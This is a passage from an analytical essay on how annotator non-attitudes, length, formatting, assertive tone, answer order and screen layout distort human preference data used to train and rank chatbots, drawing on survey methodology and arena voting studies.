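So the view is defensible only in a narrower form: choices are good evidence of what people want from an answer, but they don't determine what is true. Sugden also suggests that a correction is acceptable only if the people liable to make the error acknowledge it as one. Most consumers would admit that they don't read the small print when they renew their insurance, and might welcome a regulator who made the important clauses prominent. Sugden is less sure that car buyers believe they neglect fuel costs. Annotators would probably admit that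 they don't look up every date. It is less obvious that they would admit to overvaluing length, since longer answers often do contain more, but a developer could ask them.

What people believe can't always be separated from what they want. Suppose a user asks about a mild headache, and an annotator prefers "It's nothing to worry about" to "It's very probably harmless, but see a doctor if it lasts." The annotator may underestimate the risk, or may understand it and value the reassurance. Sugden doubts that ordinary people's reasoning divides into factual beliefs and separate value judgments, as it does in economic models. If that's right, a developer can't correct a recorded choice for a false belief, because nobody knows how much of the preference would remain without it.

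## The case for repairing the question instead of the answers

Suppose the annotator who preferred "It's nothing to worry about" sees the same two headache answers a month later and picks the other one. A developer who corrects choices has to decide which choice was the mistake, and a developer who takes choices as given has to train on both. Supporters of a third view would first ask whether the annotator had a preference at all. If not, the developer has nothing to correct or respect, and should look instead at the question, the screen and the working conditions.

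Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should establish that annotators' responses are preferences before debating how to combine them. They worry mainly about judgments of harm, political neutrality, emotional support and other matters of value. When one answer is clearly better than the other, they accept that annotators' choices probably reflect something stable.

### Opinions made up on the spot

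Survey researchers ran into this problem decades ago. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers the same people gave to the same political questions at different times. On several issues the correlation was very low, which suggested that many respondents had no stable opinion. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding "I don't know" as an option can greatly change the distribution of answers.

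Non-attitudes can distort a reward even when they favour neither answer. Suppose 40 of 100 annotators have a stable view about a pair of answers, and 32 of them prefer A. The other 60 have no view and pick at random, so about 30 of them also choose A. With 62 choices for A, the Bradley-Terry model gives it an advantage of ln(62/38), or 0.49. If the model used only the choices of the 40 annotators with a view, the advantage would be ln(32/8), or 1.39.

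A developer can't see this in one round of choices, because 100 annotators with firm views could also split 62 to 38. Asking everyone again would help. The 40 repeat their answers, while about half of the 60 switch by chance. Thirty switches imply about 60 guessers, and removing their 30 votes for A leaves 32 out of 40. (This only works if guessers really do guess. If they tend to pick the longer answer when they have no opinion, the subtraction gives the wrong result.)

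The psychologist Paul Slovic described a less extreme case in 1995, in which people care about what is at stake in a question but have no ready-made ranking of the options, so they construct one from whatever seems relevant at the time. He thought this happened often. One sign of it is the preference reversal, in which people choose A over B when offered both but rate B higher on a scale. If that happened in annotation, a company could get opposite rewards from the same people by switching from comparisons to ratings.

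Infante and colleagues use Joe's shifting choice of dish to question whether he has a true preference at all. A survey researcher would then measure how much his choice changes with the arrangement of the counter, and might rearrange it.

### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues turn these ideas into a procedure that treats each judgment as a response to an item under particular conditions, including the time, the wording and the order of the answers. The developer can't separate the annotator's view from the effect of the conditions with a single response, so they repeat the item with one condition changed and check whether the response changes. For either/or choices, the consistency score is the share of repeated items on which the annotator gives the same answer, and guessing would produce a score near 0.5. On a 100-point scale, two ratings can count as the same if they are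 within, say, 15 points.

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | How to detect it | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the annotator answers because the task requires it | Repeat the item later and look for large changes | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Real considerations, weighed differently on each occasion | Reword the item without changing its meaning | Improve the question and interpret the answer with caution |
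| Measurement artifact | Inattention, confusion about the task or misuse of the scale | Swap the order of the answers; look for high scores on obvious failures | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A value or taste, perhaps not yet firm | Check that answers hold up over time, across wordings and on related items | Train on it, and keep real disagreement visible |

The last two columns matter most for the dispute about bias. When choices are noisy, a developer may need a better question, a better screen or different annotators, and one who goes straight to adjusting the reward won't find out which one is needed.

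The procedure still changes the answers somewhat. Excluding non-attitudes removes votes, and Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest multiplying each annotator's contribution to the loss by a reliability score, so an annotator who scores 0.9 would count 1.5 times as much as one who scores 0.6. This weight comes from the annotator's own repeated judgments, which makes it less intrusive than the language-model flags that Horter and colleagues use. But it can still change whose views prevail, because the more consistent annotators in the harm ratings described earlier were also stricter.

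The first two categories are also hard to tell apart. Ghafouri and colleagues admit that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical behaviour, so they ask whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the item. When one annotator gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100, they called it a non-attitude because they couldn't think of a preference that would explain the scores. That seems right for a greeting. But they sorted the cases by hand and describe the sorting as interpretive, so researchers are again relying on their own judgment, this time to decide whether an annotator has a view, which is arguably as large a power as deciding whether the view is correct.

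### What a consistent annotator can hide

Annotators can pass every consistency check in the table while interpreting "helpful" differently. One may take it to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, and each can apply that meaning faithfully for months. Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental traits, call this a failure of measurement invariance, meaning that the same item measures different things in different people.

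Suppose half of the annotators read "helpful" as "informative" and choose a detailed answer about mortgages, while the other half read it as "actionable" and choose a short list of steps. The reward model gives the two answers equal scores. Perhaps all the annotators would have agreed that the first answer is more informative and the second more actionable. If so, the developer only needed to ask about each quality separately, but might instead conclude that people want different things from a chatbot and build personalised models.

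Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other tools for this problem. Differential item functioning analysis tests whether people from different groups answer a question differently even when they are similar on the trait it measures. Researchers can also examine whether answers cluster the same way in different populations, or interview annotators about how they understood the instructions.

Consistency checks can also miss the biases that started this dispute. An annotator who assumes that longer answers are better, or who always trusts a confident tone, will probably make the same choice next month, even with new wording and the answers swapped. The checks are good at finding arbitrary choices, but a choice that passes them can still be a mistake that the annotator would take back after checking the facts.

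### Annotation as a survey, and as rule enforcement

Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, point out that few machine-learning researchers are trained in data collection. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is already a kind of survey, since it elicits, filters and combines human judgments. They find current practice weak by the standards of survey research on construct validity (whether a question measures what it is supposed to measure), on defining the population whose views the annotators represent, and on how developers combine and interpret the results.

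D'Alonzo and colleagues also describe RLHF as content moderation, because it determines which outputs a model may produce. Companies tell annotators in advance how to interpret "good" behaviour, then filter out or collapse their disagreements. The researchers base their argument on a critical reading of OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation since 2017, and conclude that companies disclose too little for outsiders to judge whose values the models reflect.

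These two descriptions conflict. A pollster avoids telling people which answers are good, while a moderator needs everyone to apply the same rules. If annotators have studied pages of guidance, high consistency may show that they learned it. That is fine if the company wants its policy enforced, but their judgments are then poor evidence of "human preferences". Annotators also seem to think about the purpose of the exercise. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the norms they thought it should have.

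Annotators' working conditions are also part of the survey. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes an audit to check whether sustained stress shifts what annotators prefer. If a fraction f of judgments come from stressed annotators, and stress raises their chance of choosing one kind of answer by δ, that kind's overall share rises by f × δ. For example, if f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47, and the fitted reward gap is 0.12.

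Shared conditions make the shift harder to notice. When people in groups of size n give correlated answers, a survey loses information by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, called the design effect, where ρ is the correlation within a group. With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 20.9, so they provide about as much information as 48 independent people. The standard error of the observed share rises from 1.6 points to 7.2, more than enough to hide a 3-point shift. Checking whether annotators agree doesn't help if they have all shifted together.

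Companies rarely record how annotators are feeling, so the audit relies on indirect signs. Timestamps give the length of a session and the gaps between judgments, and the prompts show how much distressing material an annotator has recently read. An auditor would check whether preferences drift within sessions or change suddenly across annotators after an event such as a new rubric. If preferences are stable after controlling for topic, model version and rubric, the hypothesis loses support.

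The paper's main prediction is that strained annotators increasingly favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and that are slow to move on to advice. Testing this directly requires companies' internal records. The paper's other four predictions are about how finished models behave, such as giving extra validation on prompts about distress but not on neutral ones. Those are weaker tests, because a company might have deliberately trained its chatbot to comfort distressed users. The existing evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators, and nobody has yet shown the effect in people who compare chatbot answers.

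### Teaching people to answer as the algorithm expects

Every reward-learning algorithm assumes some rule by which people turn their aims into choices. When the rule fits people's choices badly, researchers usually improve the rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead tried to bring people's choices closer to the rule, using a simple delivery game.

Participants first learned how the game awards points. Reaching the destination earns 50, hitting a sheep loses 50, each move loses a small amount, and a coin earns 1. They then compared pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long. The researchers tried to get them to judge the paths by one of two rules. "Score so far" counts only the points collected along the path, which is what most algorithms assume. "Best final score" counts the highest total still reachable after the path (in this game, equivalent to a model of preference based on regret).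 The rules give different results when, for example, a vehicle picks up a coin while driving away from its destination.

The table gives the percentage of choices that matched each rule, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to influence.

| Intervention | Participants per group | Score so far | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the relevant figures beside each path | 39 to 43 | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
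| Teach the rule, then test in the same game | 10 | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Teach the rule, then test in a new game | 10 | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Change only the question | 9 | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Displaying the figures had a large effect in the first experiment, even though nobody told participants to use them. A company couldn't copy this, because it would already need to know the true rewards. Training people to calculate the relevant figure is more practical. Participants practised with feedback, then judged 50 pairs without it. But teaching "best final score" had no measurable effect once the setting changed from delivery vans to spaceships.

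In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Other participants answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about immediate outcomes shifted answers toward its intended rule by a statistically significant amount. In a follow-up game with random teleportation, a question meant to move people toward one rule had no significant effect in that direction, but significantly moved them toward a different rule. The wording of a question can therefore change people's answers, but the direction of the change is hard to predict.

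These are small experiments, and the researchers excluded many people for failing a comprehension test or preferring a path that ended in a sheep. They dropped 33 of 60 in the question experiment. In the first training experiment, they dropped one of 11 people taught "best final score" but nine of 19 in each of the other groups, so the groups may have differed in more than their training. The significance tests also compare individual choices, although each person made about 50. If one person's choices had a correlation of 0.1, the estimates would have 5.9 times the variance they would have if the choices were independent. A 22-point shift from training would probably still be statistically significant, but the 10-point shift from rewording the question might not be.

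### Measuring a preference or manufacturing one

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change only how people's underlying aims turn into choices, not the aims themselves. This is credible in the game because the researchers set the points and taught them to everyone, so they could check whether an algorithm learned the right reward from the choices. It usually did better with the influenced choices than with the control group's. The clearest exception came when they taught "score so far" in the original game. Choices fitted the assumed rule much better, but the learned rewards performed poorly, so a closer fit does not guarantee a better reward. The researchers attribute this result to a known difficulty in recovering rewards under that rule.

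Chatbot answers have no official points, so a developer couldn't run the same check. Some details also suggest that the researchers were shaping preferences more than measuring them. In the training experiments, they ended up asking people "which path has the highest score so far?" instead of which path they preferred. Answering that is closer to adding up points than to giving an opinion. For the question experiment, the researchers proposed several wordings and voted on which would best push people toward each rule, a method that would be unacceptable in an opinion poll.

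The researchers asked participants how much they agreed with the rules, on a seven-point scale from "always disagreed" to "always agreed". People taught "score so far" gave it an average of 4.2 in the original game and 4.8 in the new one, while people taught "best final score" gave it 6.3 and 6.6. Yet in the new game, the training shifted choices toward "score so far", the rule people liked less. That rule was easier to calculate, and participants found it easier to stay focused when using it. People will apparently apply a rule they only half accept if it is simple enough, although participants already followed "best final score" fairly often without training, which left less room for improvement.

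Length raises the same question. Suppose a developer replaces "Which answer is better?" with "Which answer tells the user what they need in fewer words?", and the 60:40 preference for the longer answer disappears. This would show that annotators can set length aside when told to, but not that they never wanted the extra detail. The developer could show annotators both questions and ask which one better expresses what they were trying to judge. Their answers would at least show which question they endorse on reflection, and are much easier to get while they are still working than after the data has gone into a reward model.

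### Cost, inattention and better noise models

Repeating questions costs money, and companies already pay for a great many judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that developers can repeat a small subset or target the items most likely to cause trouble. A project with 100,000 comparisons that repeated 2,000 of them would need only 2% more judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much checking it takes to improve the data meaningfully. Developers would also have to plan the checks in advance, since most widely used datasets don't include the repeated items or alternative wordings they require.

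Inattention is a simpler explanation for unstable answers. If annotators are just careless, developers can write clearer tasks and remove the worst performers without any theory of non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks and judge unambiguous items consistently. They add that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content, which carelessness alone would not predict. This reply is reasonable but doesn't rule out inattention, because a person can pass an attention check and still skim the next twenty items, and people may well skim more when the content is dull.

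A statistician might object that none of this requires new categories, since a developer could account for the inconsistency by extending the Bradley-Terry model with a separate reliability for each annotator and a separate difficulty for each item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that such models are available but argue that a single scale of noise hides the difference between a response with no information about values and one that is informative under a particular wording. The two kinds of response need different treatment, and fitting a model to the answers cannot fix a bad question.

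The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, since both have reason to want the same data. The earlier calculation with 60 guessers was a simple noise model, and it recovered the right answer only because everyone had answered twice. A richer model needs repeated items and varied wordings as much as the consistency checks do.

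## How much length and formatting sway human judges

An annotator who always picks the longer answer passes every consistency check, so repeating the question won't reveal how much length sways people. Researchers have instead analyzed large collections of votes and found that longer and more heavily formatted answers win more often. It is harder to tell whether the voters mistook length for quality or wanted what the longer answers included.

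### Bold text, length and vocabulary in French votes

The French government runs Compar:IA, a website where people type a question, read answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 votes in French, leaving out ties. Some people kept chatting after they voted, so the researchers measured only the text on the screen at the time of the vote.

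They started from the Bradley-Terry model, but gave a strength to each AI model instead of a reward to each answer. Next they measured features of the two answers, such as the number of bold phrases, and subtracted B's value from A's. They divided each difference by its standard deviation, so that one unit is a typical gap for that feature. Then they added the differences to the formula and fitted everything at once:

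P(A wins) = logistic(s(A) − s(B) + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + …)

Here, s is a model's strength, d is the difference in one feature, and c is the weight the fit gives that feature. Because each AI model has its own strength, the weight for bold comes from answers that use more or less bold than the two models usually do, and doesn't just reflect popular models using a lot of it.

The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature than its rival.

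| Feature | Fitted alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | | | +16.8% |

These effects are modest. Between two equally strong models, an 11% increase in the odds raises a 50% chance of winning to 52.6%, and the 8.3% increase for length raises it to 52.0%. The formula that included formatting classified 63.5% of votes correctly, and adding length and language raised that only to 64.2%.

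Most of the numbers shrink from left to right because the features occur together. Long answers tend to have more lists and more bold text, so the estimate for a feature fitted alone includes the effects of the features that usually come with it. Fitting them together divides the effect among them. The estimated effect of bold text is more than twice as large when it is measured alone as when everything is measured. The last column uses only the 127,092 votes for which every measurement was available, but the smaller sample doesn't explain the drop, because on those same votes bold falls from 20.4% to 11.0% when length and language are added.

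Vocabulary variety is the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words. It has almost no correlation with total length, and its estimate stays fairly stable when the researchers change the details of the measurement. It is also difficult to see as a bias, since nobody can spot varied vocabulary at a glance, and an answer may score highly because it uses the specific terms the question requires.

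Length matters less to judges when answers are already long. One standard deviation of extra length is associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6.3% among longer ones. Judges would vote this way if they wanted enough detail and didn't care about length beyond that. They might also vote this way if they took length as a rough sign of effort but stopped being impressed by it after a page or so.

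Judges seem to use bold text as a shortcut more than they do length or vocabulary. In conversations with a single question, bold text is associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning. With two or more questions, this falls to 3.1%, while the associations for length and vocabulary change much less. Perhaps people rely on layout when they know little else about the two models. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the drop may instead reflect differences between those who continue and those who stop.

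### Adjusted rankings were no closer to measured ability

Small effects can still move a model many places when many models have similar ratings. After the full adjustment, 36 of the 116 models moved by ten ranks or more. gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and GPT-5.3, which is more concise, rose 43. The website's own live ranking uses a separate adjustment for length and formatting. In July 2026, turning it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

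This looks like a successful correction to anyone who already believes, for reasons other than the votes, that GPT-5.3 is the better model. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore ran a fairer test. If length and formatting merely mislead voters, removing their influence should bring the ranking closer to tests of ability that don't depend on votes.

It wasn't shown to do so. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the votes and the test rank the models in the same order.

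| Test of ability | Models compared | Raw ranking | Adjusted for formatting | Fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index (a broad composite) | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |

The researchers used seven such tests. The ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less with each of them than the raw ranking did, and the fully adjusted ranking agreed less with six. None of these differences is statistically decisive, so the adjustment may not have made the ranking worse.

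This result removes the easiest argument for correction, that the corrected numbers are plainly nearer the truth. But it doesn't show that voters were right to favour length and bold text. Some of the tests covered only ten or so of the ranked models, and the comparison with the Epoch index left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, which moved the most. The tests also measure only whether a model solves a problem, and a clear layout can help a reader without making the solution more correct. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side and saying what the adjustment removes.

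### When the longer answer wins 72% of the time

A smaller experiment in October 2026, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), produced a much higher figure. Ten AI systems each trained a chatbot from the same starting model. People at a conference and online then compared the chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot had written each one. Of the 999 votes that picked a winner between answers of unequal length, 72% went to the longer answer. The longer answer won 57% of votes when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

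Careless voting is an unlikely explanation. The researchers counted a vote only if the person had spent enough time to read both answers, and voters passed 100 of 102 checks in which one answer was off-topic. (Having time to read an answer isn't the same as reading it, of course.)

A better explanation is that many of the short answers were poor. The lowest-rated chatbot's answers had a median length of 473 characters, and a fifth were under 150. Someone who asks for advice and gets two sentences has good reason to prefer a longer answer. Huang and colleagues take the votes to mean that people wanted complete and detailed answers.

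The researchers also fitted a regression like the French one. The weight for length was 0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.37, so the effect might have been zero. Lists and bold text had larger weights, at 0.29 and 0.22. The AI systems then received the votes on their own chatbots and trained them for three more days. When people voted again, the weight for length was 0.39 and the weight for bold text was about zero. People's tastes probably didn't change that much within a couple of weeks. When long answers are also the ones with bold text and lists, the estimated weights can vary a lot between regressions on about a thousand votes.

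The second round also showed that a chatbot could do well without longer answers. The best-rated one shortened its median answer from 519 tokens (word fragments) to 305 and kept its place, and another gained 98 points against a reference model with almost no change in length. The lowest-rated one did lengthen its median answer, from 61 tokens to 508, and closed most of its gap with the reference model, even after adjustment for length.

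### How style control became a default

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, popularized adjustments of this kind. In August 2024 its users were asking why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS, the research group behind the site, answered in *Does style matter?* (2024), which introduced "style control". This method added length in tokens and the numbers of headers, lists and bold phrases as features in the Bradley-Terry fit.

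LMSYS measured each difference between two answers relative to their total, as (A − B)/(A + B). A gap of 20 tokens is therefore 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40. Length had by far the largest weight, 0.249, which means that a length difference of one standard deviation turns an even contest into about 56 to 44. The formatting features had weights of 0.031 or less. Lists had a weight of 0.111 before LMSYS added length to the formula, so most of their apparent effect came from being in long answers.

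With style control on, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. But LMSYS warned that the analysis was observational. For example, an answer that explains its reasoning step by step is longer and may also be better, but the adjustment would penalise it for its length. The group hoped to run randomised trials.

According to Huang and colleagues, style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. Arena explains in its *FAQ* that it uses the Bradley-Terry model partly because such features are easy to add. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, and Arena again warned that a positive tone may go along with better answers.

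Arena doesn't apply the same correction everywhere. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site went back to the ordinary fit for models that search the web, because style had different effects there. In May 2026 it added terms for two further biases in one type of comparison, including an advantage for models from the same company as the one the user had just been talking to. That advantage is easier to call a bias than a preference for length is, since the company's name adds nothing to the answer. Correcting for length is a reasonable choice about what Arena's ranking should measure, but the voting data didn't require it. A developer who builds a length penalty into a reward model makes a similar choice, which then affects the chatbot trained with that model.

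### Confident answers and missed mistakes

Tone provides a much clearer case of error. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) used hidden instructions to make chatbots answer either cautiously or with great authority. Crowdworkers, who were told to look things up on Wikipedia or Google, marked each answer for factual errors. The researchers then checked a sample themselves. The table gives the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

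| Tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Assertive answers contained the most errors, and the crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. The task was to find errors, so we can say that the crowdworkers did it badly without deciding what makes an answer preferable. The researchers' percentages are rough, though, because they checked only 300 answers, about 60 in each of five styles, and knew what the experiment was about. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

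The same experiments suggest that factual errors have little effect on people's overall ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, a refusal lowered the expected rating by 0.95 points and a factual error by only 0.35. Ratings also rose with assertiveness, but Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell whether confidence made answers seem better or good answers seemed more confident. Longer answers got higher ratings too, until they became repetitive, which is some evidence that people weren't simply rewarding word count.

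These experiments used chatbots from 2023, but later work has found related problems. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, had crowdworkers, experts and language models judge answers with deliberate flaws, and found the judgments too lenient toward factual errors. The influence of style also seems to depend on whose votes we look at. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained preference models on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a set of question-and-answer forums where users vote on each other's answers. With more data and larger models, the preference models got better at spotting deliberate errors and were less influenced by style. They did not get better at predicting the subjective preferences in other datasets, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the people and AI systems that judged those answers favoring longer or richer ones.

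### Why a regression can't show that length is an error

Suppose each extra fact in an answer takes 40 words and adds 0.1 to the log-odds of winning, and voters don't care about length. A regression on word count would still give length a weight of 0.25 per 100 words, because 100 words contain two and a half facts. Now suppose a second group of voters ignores the facts and likes long answers, so that every 100 words adds 0.25 to the log-odds. Their votes would follow the same pattern and produce the same weight. Subtracting 0.25 per 100 words would be a sensible correction for the second group, but it would remove the credit that the first group gave for information.

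We couldn't tell which group we have by collecting more votes. Giving each AI model its own strength wouldn't help either, because even a single model's longer answers tend to include more facts. If models ramble when they don't know the answer, their longer answers will be wrong more often, and a regression will instead understate how much people like length for its own sake.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) contains an example of how misleading a weight can be. In its data, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Voters also favoured answers that took longer to load, even though hardly anyone likes waiting. Scale AI suggests that voters may have taken the delay as a sign of deeper thought, but allows that something it didn't measure could explain the pattern.

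In some datasets, length and quality are almost impossible to separate. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compared outputs designed to be excellent, good or intermediate, and the better output was longer in 99.3% of pairs. People chose the better output 66.9% of the time, but someone judging only by length would make nearly the same choices as someone judging only by quality.

### Words without information, information without words

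An experiment has to break the link between the two. Suppose researchers write four answers to each question:

| | About 100 words | About 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| Five useful facts | Plain | Padded |
| Ten useful facts | Dense | Full |

Most ordinary votes are closer to a choice between a plain answer and a full one, which has both more words and more information, so they can't separate the two effects. The experiment would compare plain answers with padded ones, which add words but no information, and with dense ones, which add information but no words. The software would choose the pairs at random and shuffle their positions. If padded answers beat plain ones 60 to 40, people are responding to the words themselves. If padded and plain answers tie while dense ones beat plain ones, the length effect in ordinary votes is probably a preference for information. About 800 independent votes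 per comparison would give the usual 80% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55%, so the experiment would be affordable.

Formatting is easier to test because researchers can add or remove bold text without changing a word. Zilinskas and colleagues call for such trials. They predict that if layout works by guiding attention, it will sway judges more after one question than after a long conversation.

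Padding a response without changing its quality is hard, because extra words can make an explanation easier to follow or a reply warmer, and ten facts in 100 words may be unpleasant to read. In a follow-up to the original comparisons, *JudgmentBench* asked the same annotators to choose between the excellent output and a new, longer one. It reports that the findings are compatible with people responding more to which output is longer than to how much longer it is. It warns, however, that the longer outputs may have contained more useful analysis, and that generating them to a target length may have changed their quality in other ways. Researchers would therefore need independent readers to check that the padded version contains the same facts as the plain one and is no clearer.

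Even if voters favored the padded answers, that wouldn't prove they had made a mistake, because some people may enjoy a leisurely answer. The researchers could mark the sentences that add nothing, show voters the same pair again and let them change their votes. If most of those who chose the padded answer then switched, that would be good evidence that they had mistaken length for substance. The choices of those who didn't switch could reasonably be treated as preferences. A comparison group should vote twice without seeing the marks, since some people change their minds anyway.

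## How much order, wording and anchors sway annotators

Order, wording and anchors come from the way a developer collects judgments, so researchers can vary them without changing the answers. This makes their effects easier to measure than those of length, which is part of the answer itself. But many of the best experiments concern other labelling tasks, such as marking tweets as hate speech, and people comparing chatbot answers may behave differently.

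### Left or right

On Compar:IA, a French site where people compare two answers side by side, model A won 49.94% of the 137,293 votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed. The standard error is about 0.13 percentage points, so even a half-point preference for one side would probably have shown up. Model A's share stayed between 49.6% and 50.7% in each of the site's four modes, including the one where users choose which models to compare.

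The roughly even split between A and B is good evidence that position hardly matters, provided that "A" in the data still means the same side of the screen. If software shuffles the sides before people vote, a habit of picking the left answer gives the left side more than half the wins. But if someone shuffles the labels after the vote, A wins about half the time whatever habits people have. Zilinskas and colleagues call the result consistent with the dataset's "balanced construction", so it's unclear how much of the balance comes from the voters.

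In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time, but all three language models that also judged the answers leaned toward the second one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it more than 60% of the time. Developers who replace human comparisons with AI ones may therefore have more reason to worry about position bias.

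An even split can also hide opposite position biases, if some annotators favor the option on the left and others favor the one on the right. Showing the same annotators the same pair twice, with the sides swapped, would reveal this.

### One screen or two

The order of the questions is a separate issue from the order of the answers. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) asked 917 crowdworkers whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They randomly assigned each worker to one of five layouts, and workers in every layout labelled the same 3,000 tweets. The table gives the share of positive labels.

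| Layout | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Splitting the questions across two screens raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by about seven points. Swapping the two screens made much less difference. When workers finished one question for all their tweets before starting the other, whichever question came second got fewer positive labels. Kern and colleagues suggest that tired workers may have done the second batch less well. They also cite an earlier experiment, led by Jacob Beck, that found a larger order effect. Workers labeled 46.6%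 of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second, while the share labeled offensive barely changed.

Kern and colleagues then trained BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each layout and tested each model on the labels from all five. For offensive language, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on positive and on negative cases) ranged from 77.2% to 80.2%, and the one-screen labels produced the worst model. For hate speech, it ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%. No model did better on labels from its own layout than on labels from the others. Models trained on different layouts also disagreed about individual tweets, but training is partly random, so two models trained on identical labels would disagree somewhat too. Overall, the layout had a modest effect on the models, although it clearly changed the labels.

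Kern and colleagues offer two interpretations of such effects. If each tweet has one true label, the effects are errors. If the labels from every layout are equally valid, the researchers changed what "offensive" meant in their data by changing the screen layout. We can't tell from the experiment which interpretation is right.

These results probably apply more to ratings of single answers than to comparisons. If the layout makes an annotator stricter, they may rate every answer lower. In a comparison, the extra strictness applies to both answers, so much of it should cancel out.

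### The item before

Each judgment an annotator makes can also influence the next. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) looked for this effect in older crowdsourced datasets. In one, workers rated machine translations on a 100-point scale. The researchers predicted each rating from the worker's previous rating, after controlling for the average score that good workers gave the translation. Any remaining link between the two ratings suggests that the earlier one influenced the later one.

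For good workers, the link between one rating and the next was real but small. If the previous rating was one standard deviation higher, the next was 0.03 standard deviations higher, compared with 0.19 for workers who failed the quality checks. The figure for good workers fell from 0.044 in the first third of a session to 0.015 in the last, perhaps because people need time to settle on how to use the scale.

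In other tasks the effect was reversed. When workers judged which of two events happened first, their odds of giving a label were about 40% lower if they had just given it, excluding workers who gave the same label every time. Workers may have expected the labels to alternate, as gamblers expect red after a run of black. They may also have judged each item by contrast with the ones before it. One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) noticed giving lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective texts in a row.

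A developer therefore can't correct for the previous item's effect by subtracting a fixed amount, since even the direction of the effect depends on the task.

### The end of a conversation

Recency could matter most when annotators rate a whole conversation. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) explains that psychologists expect the beginning and end to count for more than the middle, and the end to count most when people judge immediately, as annotators usually do.

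The evidence from chatbots is limited and mixed. *Tartan* (2018), which describes a chatbot built for Amazon's Alexa Prize competition, reports on a model trained to predict users' ratings from 15,576 conversations. The model's typical error was 1.24 rating points when given only the second half of a conversation and 1.44 when given only the first. This suggests that the end mattered more, but a conversation that breaks down usually stops there, so the worst moments tend to fall in the second half whether or not people give them extra weight. The paper describes the analysis as a first step.

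*Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark for long conversations, instead cites work by Gooding and Grefenstette as showing that early turns disproportionately influence perceived quality. The benchmark has a formula that can weight the first two turns differently, but its main configuration gives all ten turns a weight of 0.1, so those scores don't test whether early turns matter more.

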